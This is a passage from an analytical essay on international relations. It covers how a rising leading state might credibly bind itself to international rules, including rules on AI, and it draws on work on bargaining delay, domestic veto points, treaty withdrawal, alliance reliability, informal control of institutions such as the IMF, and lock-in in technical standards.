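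In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives an average wait of two years. The delay depends partly on the assumption that governments have only two deals to choose from. When they can offer any compromise, they settle at once in some versions of the model and still hold out in others.

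Fearon's evidence is suggestive, and he describes his comparisons as rough. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. Russia and Japan have gone for decades without settling who owns the southern Kuril islands, and the dispute has done both some harm. Governments agree much faster on short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets, which lasts only weeks. Fearon also warns that governments may not bargain seriously when they think nobody can enforce the result. A quick agreement on strict-sounding rules may therefore be a sign that governments don't expect the rules to be enforced.

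A declining leader values rules because they last, but their permanence also gives other states a reason to fight over every clause. In Fearon's model, the state that suffers less from having no agreement tends to hold out longer and get its preferred terms, and a growing lead will often put a rising leader in that position. Weaker states that need to hurry may have to accept a poor deal. They could ask for a short-term agreement with regular renegotiation, as some international regimes already provide, so that there is less to fight about at the start. But the rising leader could then ask for more at each renegotiation.

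## Transparency and veto points at home as guarantees to other states

A rising leader can gain by leaving an agreement once its power has grown, so weaker states want to know what would deter it from leaving. They can seldom impose a large enough penalty themselves, but the leader's own voters, legislators, courts or creditors might. Ikenberry relies on this when he argues that democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states.

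### English kings and their lenders

The best-known example comes from public borrowing. A king who borrows has much the same problem as a leading state that promises restraint, because nobody in the country is strong enough to make him pay. England's Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, often repaid them late, and dismissed judges who resisted. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors.

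After Parliament removed James II in 1688, it took firm control of taxation and spending, and judges became much harder to dismiss. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these changes made the government's promises to lenders credible. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during a war with France. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

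In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), Kenneth Schultz and Weingast apply the argument to rivalry between states and argue that a state can become stronger by accepting limits at home. France had far more people than Britain, but the French crown defaulted repeatedly and paid more to borrow, while Britain could finance one long war after another. They make a similar argument about the Cold War, in which the United States could borrow for a military build-up while the Soviet Union had to cut its own people's consumption.

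David Stasavage's *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) finds, however, that England's borrowing costs depended partly on which party was in power. Lenders did better under the Whigs, many of whom owned government debt, than under the Tories, who had more support among landowners. So Parliament protected the government's promise to lenders when enough of its members wanted that promise kept. Unlike English lenders, who could vote and sit in Parliament, foreign governments have no vote or seat in Congress, so they have to find Americans who also want the United States to keep its promises.

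### Foreign access to American decisions

Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, describe American leadership after 1945 as "penetrated hegemony", meaning that the states under American leadership could influence American politics from within. Authority in the United States is divided among a president, two houses of Congress, courts and fifty states, so a foreign government that gets nowhere with the State Department can try a Senate committee, or the governor of a state where a carmaker from its country has a factory. Decisions also take a long time and involve public argument, so allies can usually anticipate them.

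Deudney and Ikenberry argue that this access changes how weaker states behave. Officials, companies and experts from different countries deal with one another constantly, which gradually brings their aims closer together. Weaker states also feel represented, which adds to the leader's legitimacy. Some realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, had criticised the United States for lacking a strong central authority over foreign policy. Deudney and Ikenberry think this lack made American leadership acceptable.

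Deudney and Ikenberry's main Asian example is Japan. Japanese companies lobbied in Washington with considerable success, particularly on trade, while Americans had no comparable access in Tokyo. Deudney and Ikenberry treat this imbalance as compensation for Japan's subordinate position in the alliance. They also suspect that other states would have resisted Japanese leadership more than American leadership, because outsiders had difficulty influencing Japanese policy.

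Japan's experience also shows the limits of this transparency. In the summer of 1971, President Nixon announced that he would visit China and then ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, both with almost no warning to Japan. Leaks and open debate were as common as ever in American government, but a president and a few advisers could still make such major decisions in private.

Access helps a foreign government most when a powerful domestic group wants the same thing. A Japanese carmaker with a plant in Tennessee has workers, suppliers and a congressional delegation on its side, while a government that wants to inspect American weapons has few domestic allies.

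Ikenberry argues that Western institutions reassured even the Soviet Union, and that its leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because these institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. But the Soviet government was also desperate for money, and West Germany agreed to pay it 12 billion marks and lend it another 3 billion without interest. It is hard to know how much the reassurance contributed.

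### Whether voters punish broken promises

In political science, "audience costs" are what a leader loses with the public by backing down from a threat or breaking a commitment. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) sets out the usual argument that a broken promise damages the country's reputation and makes other states less willing to deal with the leader who broke it. Voters then have a reason to choose someone whom foreigners will trust, even if the breach benefited them. Leaders are much easier to remove in a democracy, so democratic leaders have more to fear from breaking a promise.

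Some evidence supports the first part of this. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, which Chiba and colleagues cite, people were much more willing to support military action for an ally than for a non-ally, and they gave the alliance promise as a reason. But respondents in an experiment are reminded of the promise, while voters in an election are also thinking about prices, immigration and whether they like the candidate. A president in a second term also won't face voters again.

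A leader may also have won office by promising to leave the agreement, so staying would break a promise to voters. Democracies argue about foreign policy in public, so other states can see this in advance and prepare, but that doesn't make the existing commitment more believable.

### Veto points

A veto point is a body or procedure that can block a change in a state's policy. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002), the standard work on the subject, argues that policy becomes harder to change when more people or bodies hold a veto and when their preferences differ more.

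Suppose an agreed rule sets how strictly outsiders may inspect a country's AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the rule stands at 6. The president wants 2, the Senate wants 8, and each accepts a change only if it brings the rule closer to the level it wants. The president will therefore accept only a level below 6 and the Senate only a level above 6, so the rule stays at 6.

Now suppose an election produces a Senate that wants 3. Both sides then prefer a looser rule and can easily agree to move it to 2 or 3. If the House of Representatives also has to consent and wants 5, it will accept nothing below 4, so the inspections remain fairly strict. If the House wants 3, its veto gives foreign governments no extra protection, so they need to consider who controls each body as well as how many bodies there are. The same constitution protects an agreement better when parties that disagree about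 loosening it share power than when one party that wants to loosen it controls everything.

Outsiders sometimes help create such limits. Deudney and Ikenberry recall that after 1945 the occupying powers imposed "peace constitutions" on Germany and Japan, and that both publics came to support them. These constitutions restricted the use of armed force, and both countries chose not to build nuclear weapons. But governments can loosen such limits without amending the constitution. In 2014 Japan's cabinet reinterpreted the pacifist clause to let Japanese forces help an ally under attack in some circumstances, and parliament passed the necessary laws the following year.

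### Getting into a treaty and getting out

The president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. In March 1920, the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the Treaty of Versailles, which created the League of Nations, but this was seven votes short of two thirds. Presidents have since made the great majority of international agreements through ordinary legislation or on their own authority.

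The Constitution does not say how the United States leaves a treaty. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the communist government in Beijing. The treaty allowed either side to leave with a year's notice, and Carter gave that notice without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

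In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who had the power to end the treaty. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question for the president and Congress to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought a court could decide it, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president, which it had not done. Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the substance. The treaty ended, and presidents have generally treated the outcome as permission to end treaties on their own. When 32 members of the House sued over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a federal judge dismissed that case too.

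Congress formally took a position on NATO in December 2023, when a new law forbade the president to suspend or end American membership without either the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to congressional committees. This seems to meet Powell's objection, because a president who withdrew anyway would be violating a statute.

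The law may still not prevent a president from withdrawing from NATO. In December 2019, Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. While the first Trump administration was leaving the treaty in 2020, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that this requirement was unconstitutional because the power to withdraw belonged to the president. A president could use the same reasoning against the NATO law. Anyone challenging the withdrawal would then have to persuade a court to hear the case, and courts rarely let individual legislators sue over an injury to Congress as a whole.

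A president can also weaken an alliance without leaving it. The North Atlantic Treaty obliges each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which leaves much to the president's judgement. Troop cuts are another way to weaken the alliance, and in December 2025 Congress restricted those that would keep American forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days.

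Rejoining a treaty may be harder than leaving it. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Jean Galbraith argues in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that a later president can generally rejoin a treaty under the Senate's original consent. If courts or foreign governments disagreed, that president would need 67 votes in a full Senate to rejoin a treaty that a predecessor had left unilaterally.

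A statute offers somewhat better protection than a treaty alone. If Congress writes an agreement's requirements into domestic law, the president cannot repeal them by leaving the agreement. Rules on AI would probably need such a law anyway, because private companies own most of the systems. However, the president decides how vigorously to enforce the law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Trump administration kept postponing enforcement for the rest of the year, and the app remained available.

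### Do democracies keep their promises?

Military alliances are the best-studied test, because a war shows whether a state will do what it promised. When Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues compared each treaty's wording with what happened, they found that states had honoured 74.5 per cent of the alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1945. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) recounts two studies from the 1980s that found allies joined the war in only 27 and 23 per cent of cases. But many treaties promise only consultation or neutrality, so an ally that stays out has not necessarily broken its promise.

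In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break alliance treaties, and that major powers were more likely to, presumably because they depend less on their partners. A leading democracy is both, so its allies can't draw a simple conclusion from her results.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001. They found that when a leader with a different base of domestic support came to power, non-democracies became more likely to end an alliance early, while the change had no effect in democracies. This is fairly strong evidence that a democracy's commitments can outlast the government that made them, at least in ordinary times.

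Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) reached the opposite conclusion about democratic allies. They looked at whether states intervened in their partners' wars and found democracies less reliable. They argue that shifting majorities and regular changes of leader can undermine a commitment that an earlier government made sincerely.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Leeds and colleagues measure whether states leave alliances early, while Gartzke and Gleditsch measure whether states intervene when an ally is at war. A state can stay in an alliance for fifty years and still fail to intervene when its partner needs it.

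Democracies also tend to promise their allies less. Chiba and colleagues examined 536 alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, allowing for the threats the members faced, how far their interests matched and whether they were at war. The estimated probability that an alliance promised only consultation was 0.20 if none of its members was a democracy, 0.35 if half were and 0.55 if all were. Democracies also put more conditions on their defence pacts. The United States, for example, limited its duty to fight under the Southeast Asian defence treaty of 1954 to "communist aggression", so that it would not have to help Pakistan in a war with India.

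Chiba and colleagues think democratic leaders promise less because they expect breaking promises to hurt them. Democracies may therefore look unreliable on a measure based on joining wars when they have only promised little. They may also look more reliable on a measure based on broken promises than they would if they promised as much as other states do. A weaker state can rely more on a democracy's signature, but will find it harder to get a democracy to sign a demanding agreement.

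Location may also explain some of the apparent democratic advantage. Gibler and Nieman (2019), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, argue that democracies cluster in peaceful regions, where states seldom call on their allies. They studied alliances that ended between 1920 and 2001 and found that the surrounding political environment explained reliability, while the type of government did not. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (2023), they point out that shared democracy did not stop France from abandoning Czechoslovakia in 1938. They advise NATO's eastern members to ask for troops, training and weapons as well as promises.

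How well the United States has kept its alliance commitments depends heavily on how fulfilment is defined. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, whose work Storm reviews, extended the count to 2003 and found that states fulfilled 50 per cent of all alliance commitments and 41 per cent of defence pacts. Their data imply that the United States had fulfilled none since 1945. Storm objects that such counts leave out alliances that prevent wars, and that the definition ignores help short of fighting. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States reinforced its fleet and escorted supply ships but did not join the fighting. Taiwan kept the islands, so it seems unreasonable to count this as a failure.

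*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, November 2025) provides the newest estimate, that states honoured about two thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two centuries. The rate was lower after 1945, especially for alliances with several members, but a few closely related cases account for much of the difference.

All these studies concern promises to help. Weaker states also want a leading state to promise not to use its strength against them. Wartime alliance records are poor evidence about that kind of promise, because a democracy might reliably defend its allies while refusing any limit on what it can do to them.

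### Private laboratories and classified programmes

Public debate mostly shows what a government intends, but other states also need to know what it is able to do. In the past they could often observe this directly. A battleship, for example, took years to build in a dock that foreign naval officers could watch. An AI model is harder to observe because it is a set of files, and a company can use it internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

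Elected politicians may not know about a secret programme either. In 1943 Harry Truman chaired the Senate committee that investigated war spending. The War Department asked him to stop looking into certain plants, which were part of the atomic bomb programme, and he agreed. Nobody told him about the bomb until he became president in April 1945. Foreign governments could therefore have had full access to the Senate and still learned nothing about the programme.

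Other governments can test the AI models that companies release, but these models show only the minimum that the leading state can do. The published rankings that put American companies ahead of Chinese ones are based mainly on released models. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than their rivals do, the real gap is wider than the rankings show.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several American models before their release, which is probably the closest thing in AI to penetrated hegemony. But this access depends largely on the companies' willingness to cooperate. Rules that require disclosure have been fragile or narrow. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. No veto point prevented this, because the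 order had never gone through Congress. A California law of September 2025 required large developers to send the state summaries of the dangers they saw in models used internally, but it kept those summaries from the public, and therefore from foreign governments.

The speed of AI progress causes a further problem. A member leaving NATO must give a year's notice, which gives its allies time to react, but a lead in AI could change substantially in a year. The veto points that stop a president from loosening a rule can also stop anyone from updating it. If a treaty required inspection only of models above a certain size, and companies learned to get the same abilities from smaller ones, the rule could stay in force while covering less and less of what worried other states.

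Congress could reduce some of these difficulties by giving allied testers a legal right to examine the most capable models before companies or the armed forces use them internally. It could also adopt the congressional oversight of AI-derived weapons that some have proposed. A president might refuse to enforce the testing law, as happened with the TikTok law. But the testers would know if they were turned away, so their governments would have some warning before the effects of a new capability became obvious.

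## What keeps a leading state inside an institution, and how it keeps its discretion

Even a president whom no court or legislature can stop from leaving an institution may stay, because the country would lose more than it gained by leaving. Political scientists call institutions that members find hard to leave "sticky". Several forces can make an institution sticky, and most of them constrain a small state more than a leading one.

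### Why institutions are hard to leave

One reason a leading state stays in an institution is that replacing it would be slow and expensive. Charles Glaser points out in *A Flawed Framework* (2019) that alliances and trade organisations take time, wealth and political capital to create. A member that dislikes the rules therefore can't quickly get better ones, even though it can break the existing ones quite easily. Money already spent on an alliance is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision, because it is gone whether the state stays or leaves. The difficulty of building a replacement matters only to a leader that wants something similar, since one that would rather have no alliance at all has nothing to replace.

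Increasing returns, which economists have modelled for technical standards, also discourage exit. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, and a country that left would lose the tariff promises of the other 165 at once. A small exporting country would struggle to renegotiate them, but the United States would find it easier because foreign firms badly want access to its market. Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), notes that the United States can often get more by bargaining with one country at a time than by going through the WTO.

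Rules also create supporters at home. When governments lowered tariffs under the GATT, trade grew, and so did the number of firms and workers who depended on it. Robert Jervis made this point in his 2002 exchange with Schweller and Nau, but added that such groups seldom prevail when an issue is crucial and top leaders have strong convictions. He also says that officials who are in the habit of taking a certain kind of problem to NATO will probably take the next one there too, unless vital interests are involved.

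One of the forces Jervis lists is that a state may never build a capability because an institution makes it unnecessary. West Germany did not develop nuclear weapons, partly because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy, met many of its needs for security and status. American pressure also mattered. Glaser recalls that the United States sometimes threatened to cut its forces or abandon the alliance to stop allies from acquiring nuclear weapons.

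West Germany was a weaker member, but a leading state can also come to rely on an institution for something it does not do itself. In 1995 the US Treasury lent to Mexico from its Exchange Stabilization Fund, and Congress then restricted the fund's use. Stone argues that the United States has generally been unable to match the speed or resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in responding to foreign financial crises, which gives it a reason to keep the IMF working. This dependence may not last, however. In October 2025 the Treasury used the same fund to offer Argentina a $20 billion currency swap. A leading state can end its dependence by building the capability it lacks, though for a weapon or an advanced AI system that could take years.

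### Schweller's dilemma

Randall Schweller thinks that binding a leading state is close to a contradiction. He wrote in 2001 that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states" (quoted by Nau in the 2002 exchange). The United States can ignore an independent institution, while one it controls can restrain weaker members but not the United States itself.

Schweller's examples include the Suez crisis of 1956, when Eisenhower refused to support Britain and France, and Kennedy's adoption of "flexible response", a plan to meet a Soviet attack with conventional forces first, which the allies opposed. Glaser agrees with Schweller but doubts that these examples address the main issue, because weaker states most want protection from the leader's own power. He finds better evidence in the postwar decision to keep American power in Europe, because Britain and France did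 not trust a purely European institution to restrain West Germany.

Glaser's main objection is that when enough is at stake, a state can gain far more from breaking an agreement than it loses through damage to its reputation, and governments usually give less weight to damage that comes later. These are also the cases in which weaker states most need a leader to keep its promise. He thinks they join anyway because the alliance protects them from a more threatening state, they have no better option, or they believe the leader has little interest in exploiting them.

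Schweller states his dilemma too starkly. An institution can make breaking a rule more harmful to the leader without making it impossible. If breaking a rule would set the leader back 5 points, the leader will keep it when it could gain 3 by breaking it, and break it when it could gain 50. Most disputes between governments are about small gains, such as the duty on a particular product, so such a rule could govern the leader's behaviour for years. It would do little to restrain a leader that could gain permanent military superiority by breaking it.

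### Jervis's reply and Nau's objection

Jervis concedes that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. He thinks they work earlier, by affecting what leaders want and which tools they have when they decide. He borrows an example from Jeffrey Legro's work on the Second World War. British, German and American officers disliked chemical weapons and had neglected them between the wars, so political leaders found the weapons much less attractive once the fighting started, and nobody had to overrule a leader who was eager to use them.

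He also claims that NATO made it possible for the United States to guarantee the security of Central and Eastern Europe after the Cold War, which he doubts it would have done alone. If so, NATO led the United States to promise more. But a state can promise to defend more countries without accepting limits, and Schweller cites NATO's enlargement as evidence that American power was expanding without restraint.

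Jervis finds the effect even in the Soviet leadership. In December 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologue, argued against invading Poland, saying the Soviet Union had done so much for peace that it could not now change its position. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Polish government imposed martial law three days later and spared Moscow the need to invade.

Jervis's most important concession is that the United States can resist much of this influence because of its power and insularity. He thinks this helps explain why Schweller is more convincing than Ikenberry. Jervis's argument therefore works better for Germany and other European states than for the United States, whose restraint Ikenberry set out to explain.

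Henry Nau objects that the institutions may have little effect, and infers that the real causes are Ikenberry's own two conditions, a large gap in power and democratic members. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, had extensive and durable institutions, but it collapsed when the Soviet Union did. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, has few formal institutions, yet its members do not fear one another.

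Schweller replied that we can predict little about a country's foreign policy from the fact that it is a democracy. The United States was a democracy when it avoided foreign alliances and when it joined them, and under both high and low tariffs. This is a good argument against the view that regime type alone explains foreign policy, but Nau's position is more modest. He also gives weight to power, and American power had grown enormously between those periods.

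### What would count as evidence

Schweller proposed a test of Jervis's argument about habit and learning. If Jervis is right, members should depart from an institution's rules less often over time, even as the leading state declines. If they depart from the rules more often as it declines, the institution probably depended on that state's power all along.

The test is sensible but hard to carry out. The rules change, and a WTO member today has many more obligations to break than a GATT member had in 1950, so researchers would have to track compliance with the same rule over time. They would also need to measure the leader's compliance separately, because if small states complied more while the leader complied less, the average might show no change even though binding had failed.

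Testing Jervis's argument requires a different kind of evidence, because a government leaves little record of an option it never considered. Historians could look for weapons programmes that officials proposed and then dropped because an alliance already met the need. They could also compare the options that ministers discussed before and after their state joined. To separate Nau's explanation from the others, they would need a case in which a member became less democratic, or the power gap closed, while the institution stayed the same. If the leader still showed restraint, Nau's two conditions would not be enough to explain it.

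NATO's survival after the Cold War is limited evidence that institutions bind leading states. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that without the Soviet threat the United States would probably abandon the continent. Keohane and Martin (1995) quoted the prediction against him when NATO still existed five years later. Its survival is fair evidence against the view that only a shared enemy holds an alliance together. But Jervis could attribute it to habit, Nau to shared democracy, and Schweller to the allies' belief that American intentions were benign. We would learn more about binding from a case in which the leader gave up something valuable to obey a rule it could have broken with little penalty.

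### Vetoes, weighted votes and escape clauses

Leading states usually negotiate some discretion into the rules beforehand rather than rely on being able to break them.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions against itself. It can also block any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that would remove its veto. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other fourteen members of the Council supported him.

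The United States can block major IMF decisions on its own, although the IMF has no formal veto. It has 16.49 per cent of the votes, which leaves the other 190 members short of the 85 per cent that major decisions need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Members' votes depend mainly on their quotas, the core financial contributions that roughly follow the size of their economies. The IMF (2016) lists quota changes and gold sales among the decisions that need 85 per cent. Most ordinary decisions, such as approving a loan, need only half the votes, so the United States cannot block them alone.

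The United States kept this veto despite a large fall in its share of the votes, because members raised the threshold for amending the IMF's founding agreement from 80 to 85 per cent in 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the lower share as an American choice that let new members in and reduced what the United States had to contribute, while protecting its veto.

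A high threshold also has a drawback for the largest member. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports a finding by Dennis Leech, who measured voting power by how often a member's vote would decide the result. He found that American voting power in the IMF is much greater than the American share of votes, but falls steeply as the required majority rises. Suppose four members have 40, 20, 20 and 20 votes. Under simple majority, the largest member is decisive in six possible winning groups and each of the others in two, so it has half the voting power. If a decision needs 85 votes, all four must agree and each has a quarter. The largest member can then block any decision, but passing one is much harder because it needs every other member's agreement.

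Escape clauses let a member suspend a rule in certain circumstances. Under Article XIX of the GATT, a government can withdraw a tariff concession if a surge of imports seriously injures domestic producers. The United States did this in 1950 to protect its makers of women's fur felt hats. Czechoslovakia complained, and a GATT working party gave the United States the benefit of the doubt. Another article lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in wartime and some other circumstances. Such clauses weaken the rules, but they may also make legislators willing to accept lower tariffs.

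Agreements also differ in how quickly a member can leave. The WTO requires six months' notice, while withdrawal from the IMF takes effect the day the IMF receives the notice. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause.

### Stone's account of informal control

*Controlling Institutions* tries to explain how the United States influences ordinary IMF decisions with about a sixth of the votes, an influence its veto cannot account for. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) restates the argument and distinguishes three kinds of power. Structural power comes from having a good outside option. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get a result by bypassing the normal procedure, for example by telephoning the head of the organisation before the staff have written their proposal.

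In Stone's theory, members make an unwritten exchange over time. In ordinary times the formal rules apply, and weaker states have more say than their resources would justify. In return, the other members let the leader take temporary control when its interests are intense. This is easy at the IMF because its Executive Board, which represents the members, is weak and its management is strong, so the United States can work through the management.

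South Korea's financial crisis of 1997 is one of his cases. While IMF staff negotiated the rescue loan in Seoul, David Lipton of the US Treasury stayed in the same hotel and pressed for tougher terms. The agreement committed South Korea to open its financial markets further, which the United States had wanted for years. The Congressional Research Service notes that several statistical studies suggest American allies tend to get better terms from international lenders than other countries do.

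Using this influence harms the leader mainly through bad publicity. If the leader interferes too often, other states stop regarding the organisation as legitimate and may stop using it. Stone says the IMF lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world this way. The Security Council had the opposite problem, because the United States bypassed it when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

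An organisation's design affects how much a leading state can interfere. WTO judges had to justify their rulings with legal reasoning, so a leading state gained much less by telephoning them than by telephoning the head of the IMF. Stone expects more informality where power is more unequal and the leader's interests change more sharply.

### Whether discretion defeats binding

A made-up example shows why weaker states might accept informal control. Suppose an institution makes ten decisions. In nine of them, the leader and a weaker state each gain 2 points from following the rules. In the tenth, a crisis means that the leader would lose 30 points by following them. If the others insist on the rules, the leader ends up with 18 − 30 = −12, so it leaves. If they let it override the rules, the weaker state loses 10 points and ends up with 18 − 10 = 8. Both sides are better off with the exception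 than without an institution.

If the leader overrides the rules in two decisions out of ten, the weaker state gets 16 − 20 = −4 points and should leave. The leader therefore has to forgo most of the exceptions it would like, which limits its power even though no rule requires this restraint. The limit depends on the weaker state being able to leave. If the weaker state would lose 40 points by leaving, the leader could override the rules repeatedly.

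A leading state can therefore make discretion a condition of its membership and still be partly bound. In a trade or lending institution, that arrangement may benefit everyone. It works less well where one exceptional decision could do permanent damage, because gains from ordinary decisions cannot make up for it. A weaker state that accepted a security exception in an AI agreement would need to consider what the leader could do under that exception in a single year.

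The IMF's voting shares give some support to Stone's exchange, in which a leading state accepts fewer formal rights in return for informal control. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and has much less than a quarter of the votes. China fits badly, because it produced 17.7 per cent of world output in 2024 and has only about 6 per cent of the votes, without comparable informal influence. History and the American veto probably explain China's share better than an exchange does.

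Stone and Ikenberry also disagree about the effect of a widening lead in power. Ikenberry expects more binding, while Stone expects more informal control. Both could be right, since a very strong leader might sign extensive formal rules and then operate largely outside them. In that case, other governments would have to watch how the organisation made its decisions, because reading the rules alone would mislead them.

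### When the feedback runs backwards

Avner Greif and David Laitin, in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004), call an institution self-undermining if its own effects gradually reduce the range of circumstances in which people will keep supporting it. Their example is medieval Genoa, which from 1194 hired an outsider, the podestà, to keep peace between rival clans. The arrangement worked for a long time and made the city richer. But the clans remained rivals and spent part of their new wealth preparing to fight each other, until the podestà could no longer keep the balance between them.

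Trade rules that lower tariffs create exporters who support the rules, but they also close factories that cannot compete. Economists led by Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. A bankrupt furniture company stops lobbying against imports, but its former workers still vote, and many live in places where other jobs are scarce.

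The unbuilt capabilities that Jervis described can also strain an alliance. European allies that relied on American protection spent less on their own forces. This dependence made it hard for them to leave, but Americans came to resent the low spending, which gave American politicians a reason to want to leave. Glaser cites a 1989 study that found NATO's members had argued over who should pay almost from the beginning.

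Informal control gives other states a reason to build alternatives. After the 1997 financial crisis, several Asian governments accumulated large currency reserves, partly to avoid needing the IMF again, and in 2000 they agreed at Chiang Mai on a network of currency swaps among themselves. China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016 and holds 26.4 per cent of its votes. Many observers think one motive was frustration with its share in the older institutions. The United States has protected its own position in those institutions, most recently in 2019, when it blocked a redistribution of IMF votes that most members supported, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019).

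As these alternatives grow, the leader gains less from controlling the original institution, and its threats to ignore that institution may become more open. Stone thinks an outside option works best when the state never has to mention it. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said publicly that the IMF must speak up about the policies behind global trade imbalances "or risk being sidelined". He also said the United States remained committed to a strong and well-funded IMF.

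Even an agreement that preserves the leader's privileges can meet opposition at home. In December 2023 IMF members approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas that left the American veto intact and required no new spending by Congress. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Congress had still not approved the increase, although treasury secretaries under both Biden and Trump had supported it. Some Republicans thought it favoured China, because members had also agreed to revise quota shares later.

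## First movers in technical standards and how lasting their advantage is

Ikenberry borrowed the idea of increasing returns from economists who wanted to explain why one technology often drives out its rivals. Technical standards are a good test of the idea because it is usually clear who proposed a standard, who adopted it and how long it lasted. They also matter to a prospective AI leader because, if its companies write the standards that everyone else builds on, it may hope to keep some of its advantage without signing a treaty.

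### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever of two technologies, A and B, is worth more to them on arrival, then keeps it. For example, half the users might value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse, with each earlier adopter of a technology adding 0.5 to its value for later users.

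The first users follow their own tastes. But if A happens to get five users ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points by which anyone prefers B, so everyone chooses A from then on. A five-user lead for B is equally decisive. If users who find the two equally good follow their own taste, one technology gains such a lead after 25 users on average, and either may win. A lead of only three users raises A's chance of winning to 80 per cent, so a government that wanted A to win could achieve a lot by recruiting a few early users.

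Intervening later is much harder. Once A leads by 20, even a user who prefers B finds A worth 8 points more, so a subsidy of 5 points for B wouldn't change anyone's choice. A subsidy of more than 12 points would win over every new user and, if it lasted long enough, lock in B instead. Arthur concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, that small subsidies cannot revive the losing technology and that large ones drive out the winner.

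Now suppose A has 100 adopters and someone invents a new standard, C, which has none. A is worth 60 points to a user who likes it, 50 of them from the other adopters. To win that user alone, C must be worth more than 60. But if all 100 adopters moved to C together, they would bring the 50 points with them, and C would need to be worth only a little more than 10 in itself, plus enough to make up for the trouble of switching. Sweden managed a switch like this in September 1967, when all its drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right on the same morning, which no driver could sensibly have done alone.

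Some features of real markets make lock-in weaker than in the model. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefit of extra users eventually levels off. People also build converters, such as travel plug adaptors. Nobody in the model owns A or B, so it can explain why a standard lasts but not whether its inventor profits.

### The argument over QWERTY

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop the type bars from jamming, and to the Remington company, which took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival manufacturers soon had designs that did not jam, some with a more sensible layout, but by 1905 the main manufacturers were offering QWERTY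 too.

David attributes QWERTY's success to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in most offices, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Because typists could not easily unlearn a layout and manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

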